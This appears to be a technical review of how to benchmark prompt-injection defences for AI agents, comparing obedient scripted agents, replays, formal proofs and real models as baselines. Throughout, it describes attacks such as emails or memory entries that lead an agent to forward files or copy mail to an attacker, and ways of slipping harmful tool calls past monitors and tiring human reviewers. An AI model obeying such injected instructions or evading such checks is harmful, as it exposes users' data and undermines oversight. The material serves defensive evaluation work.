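# Reference agents and baselines for benchmarking prompt-injection defences

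## What a test of a prompt-injection defence compares

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it use tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a web page, move money or run code. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input text, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness of this design to that input text. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, with only separators between them, and the model processes it all as one sequence.

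In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no access to the agent puts instructions into something the agent will read, hoping that the model treats them as the user's own. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's inbox, and one email, from a stranger, asks the assistant to forward a file from the user's drive to an outside address. The assistant has to read that email to do its job. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the file, and fails if it only mentions the request in its summary. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls a successful attack of this kind agent hijacking.

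A defence is anything a developer adds to make that second outcome rarer. To measure its effect, a tester needs an agent that can run with the defence on or off. This is called the reference agent, and its result under attack with the defence off is the undefended baseline. Much of what a test can show depends on the choice of reference agent.

### One run, step by step

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, is a good pattern, and many later tests run on it. A single attack run goes like this:

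1. The tester picks a user task in a simulated environment. The "Workspace" environment has an inbox, a calendar, a cloud drive and 24 tools. A user task consists of a request in plain English, a piece of code that decides whether the agent fulfilled it, and a list of the tool calls that a correct solution needs.
2. The tester picks an injected task, which is the attacker's goal (forward the file), with its own check and its own list of calls.
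3. An attack function turns the goal into a text and writes it into a placeholder in the environment's data, such as the body of an email. Because the list of correct calls shows which tool outputs the agent will open, the text goes where the agent is going to look.
4. The tester assembles the agent: a model, a system prompt, and the loop that executes tool calls.
5. The defence, if it is on, becomes one more component, for instance a detector that inspects each tool output before the model receives it.
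6. The agent works until it stops. The checking code then inspects the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after. Did the file leave the mailbox? Is the summary right?

Step 6 deliberately uses no language model, because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack a model used as a judge.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected task in the same environment. The four environments of the first version give 40 × 6, 21 × 5, 20 × 7 and 16 × 9 pairs, 629 in all, and later versions have over 900. AgentDojo also runs each injected task alone, as if the user had asked for it, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a baseline for what the agent can achieve under the best conditions. This control becomes important once models start to refuse.

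Deterministic checks are reproducible but can still be wrong. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found AgentDojo cases where the injected text overwrote data the user task needed, such as the amounts on a bill the agent was supposed to pay. No agent could solve those cases, hijacked or not. Another check required exactly one new message in a recipient's inbox, so a correct message plus a stray one counted as failure. With the injection placement and the checks repaired, the same undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72% of user tasks under one of the standard attacks, up from 61%.

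### Three metrics and four cells

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack runs in which the agent carries out the injected task, as judged by the benchmark's own check. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection present, though definitions differ slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the run have no adversarial side effects, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues require only that the agent solve the user task. An assistant that writes a perfect summary but also forwards the file can therefore pass only under the second definition.

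The attack and the user's task often both succeed in the same run. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks through the reusable "skills" that agents load, recorded whether each succeeded in every run. Among runs with a successful attack, the user's task was still completed in 48% on average for one type of poisoning and 38% for another. Attack success rate (ASR) and utility under attack therefore have to be measured separately.

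ASR also averages over injected tasks that can differ widely in harm and success rate. CAISI tried five injected tasks on one agent, ranging from sending an innocuous email to downloading and executing a malicious script. The mean success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely above and below it.

A proper comparison tests the agent with the defence off and on, and with the attack absent and present, which gives four results. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the model, the tasks and the attack text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report all four results for several defences on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, and two of those defences, a tool filter and a detector, show why all four are needed. The tool filter has the model choose the tools it will need before it reads any outside data, and withholds the rest. The detector is a small classifier that scans tool outputs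 and aborts the run when it flags one.

| GPT-4o with | User tasks done, no attack | User tasks done, under attack | Injected tasks done, under attack (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

An agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR alone doesn't show whether a defence leaves the agent useful. The two defences have nearly the same ASR, but the detector raises so many false alarms that it halves the work the agent completes when there is no attack.

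The no-attack column understates how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness when it cuts the agent off from its surroundings. Wang and colleagues point out that the user's request fully specifies most benchmark tasks, so the agent seldom has to let something it reads decide what it does next. Real work often requires this, as when a user says "follow the steps in the readme file". By Wang and colleagues' count, 34 of 41 published defences cannot support such tasks without a human in the loop.

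There are two usual ways to turn the attack cells into one number:

- absolute difference = ASR with the defence off − ASR with the defence on
- relative reduction = absolute difference ÷ ASR with the defence off

The tool filter's reduction is 50.9 percentage points, or 88%. A defence can have a large relative reduction but a small absolute one. Suppose each cell has 1,000 attack runs. On an easily hijacked agent, a defence cuts successful attacks from 600 to 60, a reduction of 54 points, or 90%. On a robust agent, the same defence cuts them from 20 to 2, which is also 90% but only 1.8 points. If chance adds five successes to each defended cell, the first relative reduction falls to 89% and the second to 65%. This is a floor effect, in which the undefended rate is so low that the defence has almost nothing left to reduce and the relative figure depends on a handful of runs. If the undefended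 rate is zero, the relative reduction is undefined.

A difference of 1.8 points can occur by chance, so repeated runs are needed to confirm it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment the agent first reads the injection, then let the agent continue from there several times. The standard deviation of overall ASR between runs of the benchmark was 0.5 to 3.4 points. For agents that reason before they act, two runs of the same case disagreed up to 35% of the time.

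The baseline also has to come from the same batch of runs as the defended result. Debenedetti and colleagues report an ASR of 47.7% for undefended GPT-4o in one table and 57.7% in another. They give the model's benign utility as 69%, but it is 83% in the later comparison. A tester who takes the baseline from somebody else's table can therefore misjudge the defence's effect by ten points.

### Where defences act

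Wang and colleagues sort the 41 defences by level: 18 work on the model's input or output text, 7 on the model itself, and 16 on the agent's actions. A slightly different grouping is more useful for choosing a reference agent, because the text level combines prompt wording and input filters, which have different test requirements.

Defensive training changes the model's weights so that it follows instructions from the user and ignores those in data. Because the model itself is under test, the only meaningful "off" condition is the same model without that training, and the only meaningful agent is one built on that model.

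Some defences change the prompt without changing the model's weights. Developers put markers around tool outputs and tell the model not to follow instructions between them, or they repeat the user's request after each tool call. In the GPT-4o comparison, markers reduced ASR from 57.7% to 41.7%, and repetition reduced it to 27.8% with no loss of benign utility. A test of such a defence needs a real model, whose behaviour may change in response to the wording. A program with fixed rules would behave the same with or without the added text, so the test would measure no effect however well the wording worked on a real model.

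Filters act on what the agent reads. Some only detect a suspicious tool output, and others rewrite it. The "Sanitizer" that Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose is a second language model that reproduces each tool output without the suspected instructions, and it caught 99.5% of the benchmark's injections. A tester can measure such a catch rate without an agent, using a realistic set of clean and poisoned tool outputs. But the tester needs an agent with a model in it to find out whether the missed injections would have influenced a model and whether the summary is still good after the rewriting.

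A filter's benchmark results can depend on which text patterns it detects. The filter in *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses rules and makes no model calls. One rule removes text enclosed in the benchmark's own injection template. The rule is very unlikely to fail against that template, so its success there is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who writes an ordinary-looking email.

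Checks on the agent's actions come last in the loop. They compare a tool call with a policy, the user's request, or the origin of the data in the call, and block it if it doesn't fit. Testing them requires both harmful and harmless tool calls, along with the tools and permissions that the check consults. The source of the calls matters less, so a program that always attempts the injected task can supply the harmful ones. But such a program can't show whether the user's task still gets done after a call is blocked. *SPILLWAY* notes that a model that has read an injection keeps pursuing the attacker's task and ignores the user's, even when a check blocks the result. That system therefore puts a filter before its check.

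The tool filter from the table fits into more than one of these groups. It restricts actions, but it also needs a model to pick the permitted tools. It works well in the inbox example because summarising needs no tool that sends anything. If the user had also asked the assistant to reply to a colleague, the sending tool would be available and the filter would not stop the attack. In 17% of AgentDojo's original test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

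### The stages of a successful attack

For the file to leave the drive, the agent has to read the email, adopt the instruction as something to do, and issue the right call with the right file and address, and then nothing may block that call. The success rate is the product of the chances at each stage:

ASR = P(reads) × P(adopts, having read) × P(right call, having adopted) × P(nothing blocks it, having called)

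Filters lower the chance that the agent reads the injected instruction. Training and prompt wording lower the chance that it adopts what it reads, and checks on actions raise the chance of a block. Whether the agent makes the right call depends mostly on the model's competence and should not be credited to any defence.

Very few benchmarks report the stages separately. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that operate Android phones, using injections that told the agent to fetch the device's build number. In 40 trials of the most robust combination (the Mobile-Use framework with the model Qwen3.6:35B), the agent adopted the instruction in its reasoning or plan in 13, took at least one step towards the goal in 11, and finished in 6. The rates for the weakest combination were 92%, 89% and 82%, so an agent that adopted the instruction nearly always finished,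 compared with fewer than half the time for the most robust one. The figures are rough, because each configuration had only five trials and people assigned the labels by hand from the agents' reasoning, but the contrast is large.

Web agents show the same gap. In *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, and the pop-ups achieved the attacker's objective in 17.1%. Reporting only the 17.1% attack success rate (ASR) would make these agents look much less suggestible than they are.

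The measured attack success rate also depends on how strictly the check defines the right call. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal data to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate is 0%. Jia and colleagues scored the same banking runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways. Under AgentDojo's official check, 34% of attacks succeeded. When they counted any state-changing call that carried the attacker's details, 48% did. The difference includes cases where money went to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, although the victim would still have lost the money.

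Finer labels help, but graders disagree most about the intermediate ones. *AgentArmor* (2025) has a language model grade each run as no attack, half the actions, right actions with wrong parameters, or full attack. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging procedures to the same 14,560 runs. They found similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772) but very different numbers of partial compliances (298 and 1,060).

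A reference agent fixes some of these stages and lets the others vary, which is acceptable as long as the tester says so. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studies attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term files and later trigger a harmful action. In some experiments, the testers themselves put the text in the files. This fixed the success rate of the planting stage at 100%, so they could measure the later stage by itself.

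Results can mislead when a test's designers fix a stage without disclosing it. Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen and counted any use of them as a hijack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let undefended GPT-4o choose its own tools, its ASR fell from 74% to 9%, so most of the baseline ASR had come from the way the benchmark supplied tools.

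A deterministic reference agent is a program that attempts the injected task whenever it has read the injection. It always adopts the task and makes the right call, so the result depends only on whether it reads the injection and whether the defence blocks it. A real model may fail to adopt the task, for example by refusing, or may make the wrong call. In the inbox example, the program tries to forward the file every time it reads the injection, so the test shows whether the defence stops it. A careful model may never try, in which case the file would have stayed on the drive even with the defence switched off.

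## Deterministic agents that always obey the injection

Testers can build a deterministic reference agent in three ways, which differ in how much of the agent they keep. A direct-call harness has no agent and sends the attacker's tool call straight to the defence. A scripted agent follows fixed steps for the user's task and carries out any injected task it reads along the way. A replay adds the defence to a recorded run of a real model.

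A successful attack has four stages: the agent reads the injection, adopts it, and makes the call, and nothing blocks the call. The direct-call harness sets the probabilities of the first three stages to 1, so its attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that nothing blocks the call. The scripted agent sets the probabilities of adopting and calling to 1 but still has to read the injection. A replay repeats whatever the model did when it was recorded, without setting any of the probabilities to 1.

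### Three constructions

The direct-call harness is the shortest program:

```
for each harmful call in the test set:
    if the defence allows it: count an attack success
for each harmless call in the test set:
    if the defence blocks it: count a false alarm
```

In the inbox example, the harness submits a single call, "send this file to that address". There is no inbox, email or user. If the defence consists only of rules, the test is fast and gives the same result every time. But defences that compare the call with the user's request, or track where the address came from, lack the information they need unless the tester writes it in by hand.

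*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests four monitors, programs that approve or refuse each tool call by fixed rules, on 33 harmful calls. Some of the calls were disguised, for example with a second recipient in an address field or a number written as text. A monitor with a list of permitted tools allowed 27 of the 33 calls. Simple checks on the arguments allowed 18, hardened checks allowed 6, and a monitor that ties every permission to the user's task allowed 1.

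A scripted agent needs an environment with tools and data:

```
for each call in the user task's list:
    output = result of the call, after any filtering by the defence
    if output contains an injected task:
        for each bad_call in the injected task's list:
            run bad_call, if the defence allows it
run the benchmark's checks for both tasks
```

AgentDojo's lists of correct calls supply most of what a scripted agent needs, and its ground-truth pipeline executes such a list without a model. That pipeline never reacts to what it reads, so the tester has to add a loop that checks tool results for injected tasks and carries them out. The simplest way for the script to recognise an injected task is by a fixed string that the tester puts in every injection. This can make a filter look more effective than it is, because the filter might delete the string but leave a sentence that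 a real model would still follow, and the test would count that as a successful defence.

Aljumaily and colleagues built a simulated agent that is close to this design. It has 13 tasks of one to three planned calls, and in each task one reading step brings in the injection. The attack then adds a call or rewrites the next planned one. In the setting for a "fully compromised" model, the agent obeys with probability 1 and tries every variant in the attack library, including repeated requests for human approval.

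A replay starts from a log:

```
for each recorded step:
    if the defence changes what the model reads: stop, outcome unknown
    if the defence blocks the recorded call: stop, attack or task interrupted
    otherwise: take the recorded output and go on
if the recording ends: the defence changed nothing
```

The replay is valid only up to the first changed step, because every later call depended on what the model had read by then. If the defence blocks the call that sends the file, a live model would receive an error message and might give up, tell the user, or try to upload the file somewhere else. The recording instead continues with whatever the model did after the file was sent. A defence that adds wording to the prompt changes the input before the first step, so a replay can't test it at all.

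Some questions can be answered with only the part of a replay before the defence changes a step. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that limits agents to actions the user's request authorised, aims to let harmless runs pass without interruption and to block an attack at the first action that achieves the attacker's goal. A replay can test both. If a harmless run passes, no step has changed, so the whole replay is valid. If the defence blocks the attacker's action, the replay is valid up to the block, which is all the test needs.

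To learn what happens afterwards, the tester has to hand the run back to a live model, much as Jia and colleagues did in their AgentDojo replays. The log also has to include cases where the model obeyed an injection, because otherwise the defence has nothing to block.

### Parallax and Assume-Compromise Evaluation

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built an entire evaluation on the direct-call harness after real models had produced no successful attacks at all. Parallax, which dates from April 2026, is a design in which the process that runs the language model cannot execute anything. It can only propose tool calls to a separate process, where a checker named Shield rules on each one. Shield has four tiers:

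- Tier 0 compares the call with a written policy, for instance a ban on touching files that hold credentials.
- Tier 1 runs 37 fixed rules and a small classifier side by side, and blocks the call if either gives a clear alarm.
- Tier 2 asks a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests, which receives the call without the conversation around it.
- Tier 3 asks a human.

Fokou first ran the attacks on agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model ran without protection, with safety instructions in the prompt, and with the full Shield system. The attack success rate was 0% in all nine combinations. Because of this floor effect, the runs could not distinguish Shield from no defence.

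Fokou therefore removed the model and sent the calls directly to Shield. The paper calls this method Assume-Compromise Evaluation. The reasoning is that a sound design should hold even when an attacker controls the model completely. The test set had 280 harmful calls in nine categories and 50 harmless ones from ordinary software work, such as installing packages and sending email.

In the default setting, Shield blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls (98.9%) and none of the 50 harmless ones. The three that got through were the deletion of a temporary file, a web upload to a plausible-looking address, and a command listing the system's environment variables. The language model in Tier 2 had judged each of them without the context that might have shown they were harmful. In the strict setting, Shield blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones (36%).

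The settings differ in which actions they send to the classifier. It was trained on injection texts, so it tends to mistake an ordinary email body or file for an attack. By default, seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, skip the classifier and go to Tier 2. The strict setting sends everything through the classifier, which accounted for 14 of the 18 false alarms.

### What the 98.9% is evidence for

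The undefended figure in this evaluation is necessarily 100%, because with Shield off nothing blocks the harness from calling the tools. The fall from 100% to 1.1% therefore contains only one measurement, the 1.1% with Shield on.

Running the undefended condition is still worthwhile because it can expose test cases that don't work. *Who Guards the Guard?* (Quincozes, Souza and colleagues) tested firewalls between an agent and its tools, and its undefended condition also needed no language model. Two of its 19 original attacks failed with no firewall in place. A tester who had assumed that every attack succeeds without a firewall would have credited the firewall with stopping those two.

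A more serious problem is that Fokou changed the defence after seeing it fail on the test set. The first version of the policy did not cover certain credential files, system paths and the agent's own files. Fokou added rules for these, along with 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands, and then obtained the published result. Fokou openly describes this as the normal life of a security policy, which is fair. But the 98.9% score was measured on the cases that shaped the rules, with no separate set of new attacks to check it against.

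Quincozes and colleagues show how far such a score can fall on new attacks. Their best firewall applied fixed rules, then used a router to send suspicious text to a language model. It stopped every attack in 228 development runs, which repeated the same 19 attacks 12 times. They then froze the code and wrote 42 new attacks, of which 23 succeeded (54.76%). The new attacks did not match the router's patterns, so it never called the language model in 744 runs, and the firewall performed exactly like its rules alone. Parallax has a broader set of checks, so this result does not predict its performance. But the comparison suggests that Parallax's 98.9% is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks Fokou had not seen.

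Fokou attributes 43 blocked attacks to Tier 0, 163 to Tier 1, 73 to Tier 2 and 1 to Tier 3. These add up to 280, but the default setting blocked only 277. The figures may come from the strict setting, which did block 280. Or they may count the cases each tier decided, and Tier 2's 73 would then include the three misses.

Fokou concludes from these figures that deterministic mechanisms handle 73.6% of attacks without a language model. If the figures describe the strict setting, the default setting probably depends on the language model for more than the remaining 26.4%, since it sends seven kinds of action past the classifier.

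A language model inside the defence also limits how repeatable the test is, even though the harness is deterministic. Tier 2 produced four of the strict setting's false alarms, and Fokou warns that these may not recur in another run.

The zero false alarms come from a small sample. If a test finds no false alarms in 50 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, a task with 20 harmless calls would have at least one false alarm about 70% of the time.

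Fokou also tested the path to human approval with 12 cases, made up of five of the 280 harmful calls and seven additional legitimate actions. Only four of the 12 reached the human, and the paper describes the other eight as "caught earlier". Only five of the 12 were harmful, so at least three of those eight must have been legitimate. If "caught" means blocked, those are false alarms not included in the count of 0 in 50.

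Safety instructions in the prompt receive no score because the harness contains no model to read them. Fokou treats this as a concrete illustration of the argument that such instructions offer no protection once an attacker controls the model. However, that conclusion follows from assuming the attacker has control, and no test result could have contradicted it. The category labels also need careful interpretation, because forty of the cases are labelled "indirect injection", but each specifies a tool call to inject, and no agent reads a poisoned document before the call.

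### Did Llama 3.1 8B resist the injections or refuse the requests?

The 0% for Llama 3.1 8B is surprising, more so than the 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model from 2024. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran their 13 tasks on two open Qwen2.5 models without a defence, the 7-billion-parameter model proposed the attacker's call in 86% of attack runs and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 67%. Fokou also briefly tested another small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, by hand and found that it proposed file deletions "without hesitation".

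A model can score zero in at least three ways. It can recognise that an instruction came from a document and ignore it, which is resistance to injection. It can decline because the action looks harmful, whoever asked for it. Or it can fail to produce a valid tool call.

Fokou describes the outcome as refusal and credits the models' safety training. The pattern of results supports this. Resistance to injection usually varies with the model and the wording of the attack. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model six differently worded injections, it obeyed one in 50% of trials and another in none. A zero for three very different models, across every attack category and with or without safety instructions, looks more like a property of the requests, many of which were plainly destructive.

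Llama may have produced invalid output. In the same trials on the smaller Qwen model, two of the six attacks had success rates near zero, but only 58% and 50% of the model's outputs could be read as tool calls. Aljumaily and colleagues warn against treating those rates as evidence of robustness. Fokou's account does not include counts of Llama's refusals or invalid calls.

A direct-request control, in which the user asks for the same action, would help to show whether Llama 3.1 8B resists the injection or refuses the action itself. If it also declined the user, its 0% would be almost no evidence of resistance to prompt injection. The same model might readily forward a file or change a calendar entry on an attacker's instruction, since neither looks harmful in itself. The attacks in the preliminary runs therefore can't show whether the model is hard to hijack.

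Fokou could have kept the models and replaced the injected tasks with less alarming ones. That would have given a baseline above zero and a way to score the prompt instructions, but it would not have tested the paper's central claim that Shield holds when the model is fully compromised.

### The same defences against an obedient program and two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues put the same defences in front of their always-obeying program and the two Qwen models. The percentages are attack success rates.

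| Defence | Always-obeying program | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 86% | 66% |
| safety instructions in the prompt | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| markers around outside text, plus a detector | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| list of permitted tools | 92% | 67% | 42% |
| simple argument checks | 92% | 21% | 10% |
| hardened argument checks | 62% | 22% | 9% |
| permissions tied to the user's task | 23% | 8% | 1% |

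The columns differ in the attacks used as well as in the agents' obedience. The program tries every variant of every attack, while each Qwen model was tested on fixed injection texts, with 156 attack runs per defence.

The program's 100% attack success rate against the prompt instructions and the detector is an assumption. The simulation treats the model as compromised whatever it reads, so no change to its input can lower the rate. With real models, safety instructions cut the larger model's rate by 31 points but made no detectable difference to the smaller one's. The detector would have scored better against a scripted agent that has to read the injection before it acts.

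Testing with the obedient program reveals a difference between the simple and the hardened argument checks that testing with either Qwen model does not. The Qwen models don't disguise the arguments of a call, so both sets of checks look equally good against them. The program does disguise the arguments, and the results are 92% for the simple checks and 62% for the hardened ones. A tester with only the Qwen results might choose the simple checks, which an attacker would get past by writing an address in an unusual format. The program's advantage comes from its library of variants, so a harness that sends each harmful call in one standard form would also miss the difference.

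When the monitor tied permissions to the user's task, 23% of the program's attack runs still succeeded. These successful attacks all used actions that the task permitted, such as writing a report, but with false or deceptive content. Attacks on the real models succeeded on only one such task, a report that misstates a pressure reading. The larger model wrote the false report in all 12 of its runs on that task, and the smaller one in 2 of 12.

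Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the monitor determines which attacks can pass, while the model determines how often they do. They add that the monitor's low rates of passed attacks are partly built in, because its permissions match the benchmark's definition of an authorised action.

Multiplying a model's hijack rate by the share of calls that the defence lets through can give a wrong estimate of real ASR, because that share can differ between models. In the same results, the larger model behind the task-bound monitor proposed the attacker's call in 84% of runs and the smaller one in 64%. The monitor let through about 9% of the larger model's harmful calls and 2% of the smaller one's, even though the rules were identical, because the models fell for different injections.

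#### The case for an obedient program

An always-obeying program needs no estimate of how often a model obeys, which is easy to get wrong. For their other simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that obedience rises steadily with the strength of the attack and that a prompt instruction lowers it by a fixed amount. Their measurements on the smaller Qwen model contradicted the first assumption and showed no detectable effect of the instruction. When they replaced the assumed rates with measured ones, the worst-case results for the monitors did not change.

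The program also exposes gaps that tests with a cautious model would miss. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested the protections built into four personal-assistant agents, using a cooperative real model, Qwen3.5-122B, to carry out the attacks. Seven attacks probed how one agent, OpenClaw, controls commands and keeps sessions apart. All seven succeeded with Qwen but only three with GPT-5.5, although OpenClaw's code was the same. Testing with GPT-5.5 alone would have missed four weaknesses that could still be exploited with a different model or a more persuasive injection.

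#### What an obedient program leaves out

The program doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a particular product. A gap it finds in one of 33 calls might never matter with a model that resists injections, or every injection might lead to that call.

What an agent does after a block can greatly change the result. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent whose only protection was a human reviewer who usually caught harmful requests but tired as requests accumulated. A severe action got through in 17% of runs when the system allowed one approval request per run, 37% with two, 73% with four and 100% with no limit. The reviewer's error rates are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that allowing more requests lets more severe actions through. A harness that sends each call once would give a figure near 17%, and a program that retries without end would give 100%. A real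 model's persistence lies somewhere between the two and can only be measured by running that model.

The three constructions therefore suit different defences:

| Defence | Direct-call harness | Scripted agent | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive training, prompt wording | cannot test | cannot test | cannot test |
| filter on what the agent reads | cannot test | shows whether the injection gets through | shows whether the filter acts on the recorded text |
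| check on a single call | tests fully | tests fully | tests up to the first block |
| check that depends on earlier steps | only if the tester supplies the history | tests, if the script varies its timing | tests up to the first block |
| human approval | one decision at a time | repeated requests, if the script retries | one decision, on a realistic call |

### Proofs that treat the model as an oracle

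A test with an obedient program covers a finite list of attacks. A proof can cover all attacks of a given kind if it makes an equally pessimistic assumption about the model. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, does this for agents that plan first. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything from outside, and a monitor then allows or refuses each call. The behaviour of the language model is unknown, so Dongol reduces it to two functions and lets the attacker choose both:

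- The parser takes a piece of outside text and returns either nothing or a tool call. The call's arguments may include anything in the agent's memory.
- The oracle decides, at each step, whether the model now obeys one of the texts it has read, and which one.

A parser that returns nothing for every text represents a model that never obeys an injection. If a theorem holds for every parser and every oracle, we don't need to estimate how suggestible the model is to apply it.

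Dongol compares the attacked agent with one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. Dongol calls this second agent the "reference agent", but "never-obeying agent" is clearer, because "reference agent" could also mean the agent on which a tester switches a defence on and off.

The comparison looks for leaks. A leak is a pair of runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the attacker sends the same content and the user's secrets are σ₁ and σ₂, but what the attacker observes is different:

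Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

An agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the never-obeying agent also leaks the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ in some pair of runs, possibly with a different email from the attacker.

An assistant might answer any emailed meeting request with the user's calendar. If an attacker's email simply orders it to send the calendar and it obeys, that usually counts as a successful injection. The assistant still satisfies Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have learned the same thing with an ordinary meeting request. If the email also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, the assistant fails the definition, since no email would make the never-obeying agent reveal one.

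The definition compares which secrets an attacker can tell apart, so it doesn't measure how much a single message reveals. If an agent's normal job is to say whether a guess matches a secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure when an injection makes it send the whole secret. Dongol offers a stricter version that rules this out.

The main result is that an agent is relatively secure for every plan, parser and oracle if, when the agent first reads outside text, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. In the inbox example, the assistant would lose its sending tool when it opened the first email, so it could still write the summary but could not reply to anyone.

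The proof doesn't capture that loss, because the never-obeying agent runs behind the same monitor and also loses the tool. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure by this standard, so task completion needs a separate test. The direct-call harness has the same weakness when a tester runs it without harmless calls.

Defences that rely on prompt wording fail in any test with an agent that always obeys the injection. Dongol models markers around outside text as a reversible change to that text, and the attacker can choose a parser that undoes it. The agent is secure only if one assumes that the model respects the markers, which is what a tester would want to find out.

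#### When the model obeys

The proofs also expose a flaw in the simplest scripted agent, which carries out the injected task as soon as it reads the injection. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an email and the user approves a reply, which permits the agent to send one message with any content. The monitor blocks the attacker's message if the agent tries to send it immediately, because the user hasn't approved anything yet. But an agent that waits for the user to approve the reply can use that approval to send the attacker's message instead, along with the user's private data. Testing this defence with a script that obeys immediately would therefore miss the successful attack.

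A scripted agent that tests checks of this kind should therefore try the injected call at every later point in the task, which takes little compute when no model is involved. Dongol's method can supply such tests, because each proof that an agent leaks yields two secrets, one attacker input and an observation that differs between the runs with each secret.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The monitor's guarantees depend on conditions outside it. The formal results assume that the agent makes one call at a time, and the application must supply correct rules and sources. If an attacker has altered the address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person.

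Dongol's proofs don't cover models that decide when to obey after seeing how the monitor responded, such as an agent that changes its approach after a refusal. They also don't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because these agents have no fixed plan from which to define the never-obeying agent. Most of the agents that testers run in AgentDojo work this way.

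## Real models as reference agents: easily hijacked or strong

Testing prompt wording, or an agent's behaviour after a block, requires a real model rather than an obedient program. Testers usually choose either a model that injections hijack easily, which gives the defence plenty of attacks to stop, or the model a developer would deploy, which is typically newer and more capable.

More capable models aren't always harder to hijack, though. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested attacks on 29 commercial model endpoints through the agent's long-term memory. A planted document contains an instruction to copy all outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saves this as a company rule, and in a later session the user asks it to send a routine email. Seven endpoints sent mail to the attacker in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more did so less often. OpenAI's GPT-5 did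 it in one run of ten, and its successor GPT-5.1 did it in all ten. So a tester who wants a capable model that is easy to hijack can probably find one.

### The case for an easily hijacked model

In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that traces each proposed action back to the text behind it and allows the action only if trustworthy text supports it. They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, partly because recent prompt-injection studies had used it. Another reason was that OpenAI markets its mini models for agents, because they call tools reliably, respond quickly and cost little. The researchers also argue that a business concerned about cost and delay would deploy a model of that class.

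The choice gave them a large effect to measure. Their benchmark, AgentLure, has 320 attacks in which the user's request leaves out details that the agent must look up, often in the same text that carries the injection. Without a defence, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded (about 92), and with the monitor 3.8% did (about 12). Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The low price also matters, because they compared ten configurations, which takes 3,200 attack runs even without repeats.

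Cost is a weak reason to choose GPT-4o-mini in particular, because it supports small models in general, and small models have changed since 2024. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, also wanted a cheap model and picked GPT-5.6-Luna, from OpenAI's current range. On 40 attack cases from AgentDojo's Workspace environment, with no added defence, it completed every user task and carried out none of the attacks. Weng and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.1% for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. The two sets of cases differ, so the gap is only indicative, but a developer who picks a cheap model today may well get one that is much harder to hijack than GPT-4o-mini. Of the reasons for using GPT-4o-mini, only comparability with earlier papers still applies to that model specifically.

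This monitor consists largely of calls to GPT-4o-mini. If a tester replaces that model throughout, both the agent and the defence change, and either could cause a better result. Keeping the monitor's model fixed while changing the agent's would separate the two effects.

### A monitor needs an agent that acts

A monitor that watches for harmful actions can catch only those the agent takes. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records the requests that an agent and its helper programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. Fixed rules then raise an alert when, for instance, a process opens a private key.

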